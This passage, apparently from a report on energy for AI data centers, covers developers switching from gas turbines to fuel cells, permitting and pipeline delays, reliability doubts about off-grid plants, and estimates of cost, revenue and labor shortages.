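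The developer lowered both limits to 245 tons. After more than 7,000 public comments, it withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 92 percent less than the turbines, but they still release carbon dioxide.

The delays continued in the summer, when New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline meant to supply the fuel cells. On 23 August the state's supreme court suspended the new air permit process, and on 1 September it refused to let the process resume. The pipeline company has postponed the pipeline's opening from August 2026 to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect gas no earlier than April 2027, and full power in mid-2028.

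Nebius made the same switch in New Jersey. After the gas plant struggled to get a permit, Nebius replaced it with 328 MW of fuel cells, citing faster deployment and easier permitting. Fuel cells can face opposition too. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for a 72.9 MW installation at an Amazon data center.

Changing the equipment does less to resolve doubts about reliability. Axios reports that a small off-grid data center in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in the summer and ran on diesel generators while smoke from Canadian wildfires was already polluting the air. One such outage in a year would limit the gas plant to at most 99.7 percent availability, below the 99.9 percent that the least demanding data center customers want. The tents at New Albany appear to lack backup generators.

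OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has also reportedly gone offline for days at a time. This is weaker evidence against on-site power because the problems involved cooling equipment as well as electricity.

Jigar Shah, the former federal energy official, called these plants "a flimsy way to deploy AI" and predicted that many would never appear. Christian Okoye, who runs Occam Edge, said power engineers worried about meeting reliability targets. He compared the planned capacity to the "dark fiber" of the dot-com era, cables that companies laid and left unused. Investors know little about how reliably the plants run, and Okoye said they might refuse to finance them.

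Holbrook and colleagues answer that the potential revenue justifies the risk. They estimate that an off-grid power plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion, and write that this computing can earn $100 billion a year from customers using AI models. At that rate, revenue would cover the cost of the plant in about 20 days. At Thomas's rate of $10–12 billion a year, it would take five to six months.

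Both estimates make the plant look affordable, but neither subtracts the cost of the chips, and revenue stops whenever the power fails. The calculation also leaves out the neighbors, who put up with the noise and exhaust but get none of the revenue.

Some developers buy power from specialist companies under contracts that guarantee capacity and uptime, which moves part of the risk to the supplier. Holbrook and colleagues expect data center construction to be short 288,000 workers in 2027. To cope with the shortage, developers are assembling more equipment in factories, which can cut on-site labor for mechanical and electrical work by about 63 percent.

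Many developers that first avoided a grid connection eventually want one for reliability. Holbrook and colleagues describe projects that plan for 99 or 99.9 percent availability with their own power and expect one-tenth as much downtime once they connect to the grid. Colossus 1 began off-grid and now has a connection, and Vantage plans to connect its Virginia site.
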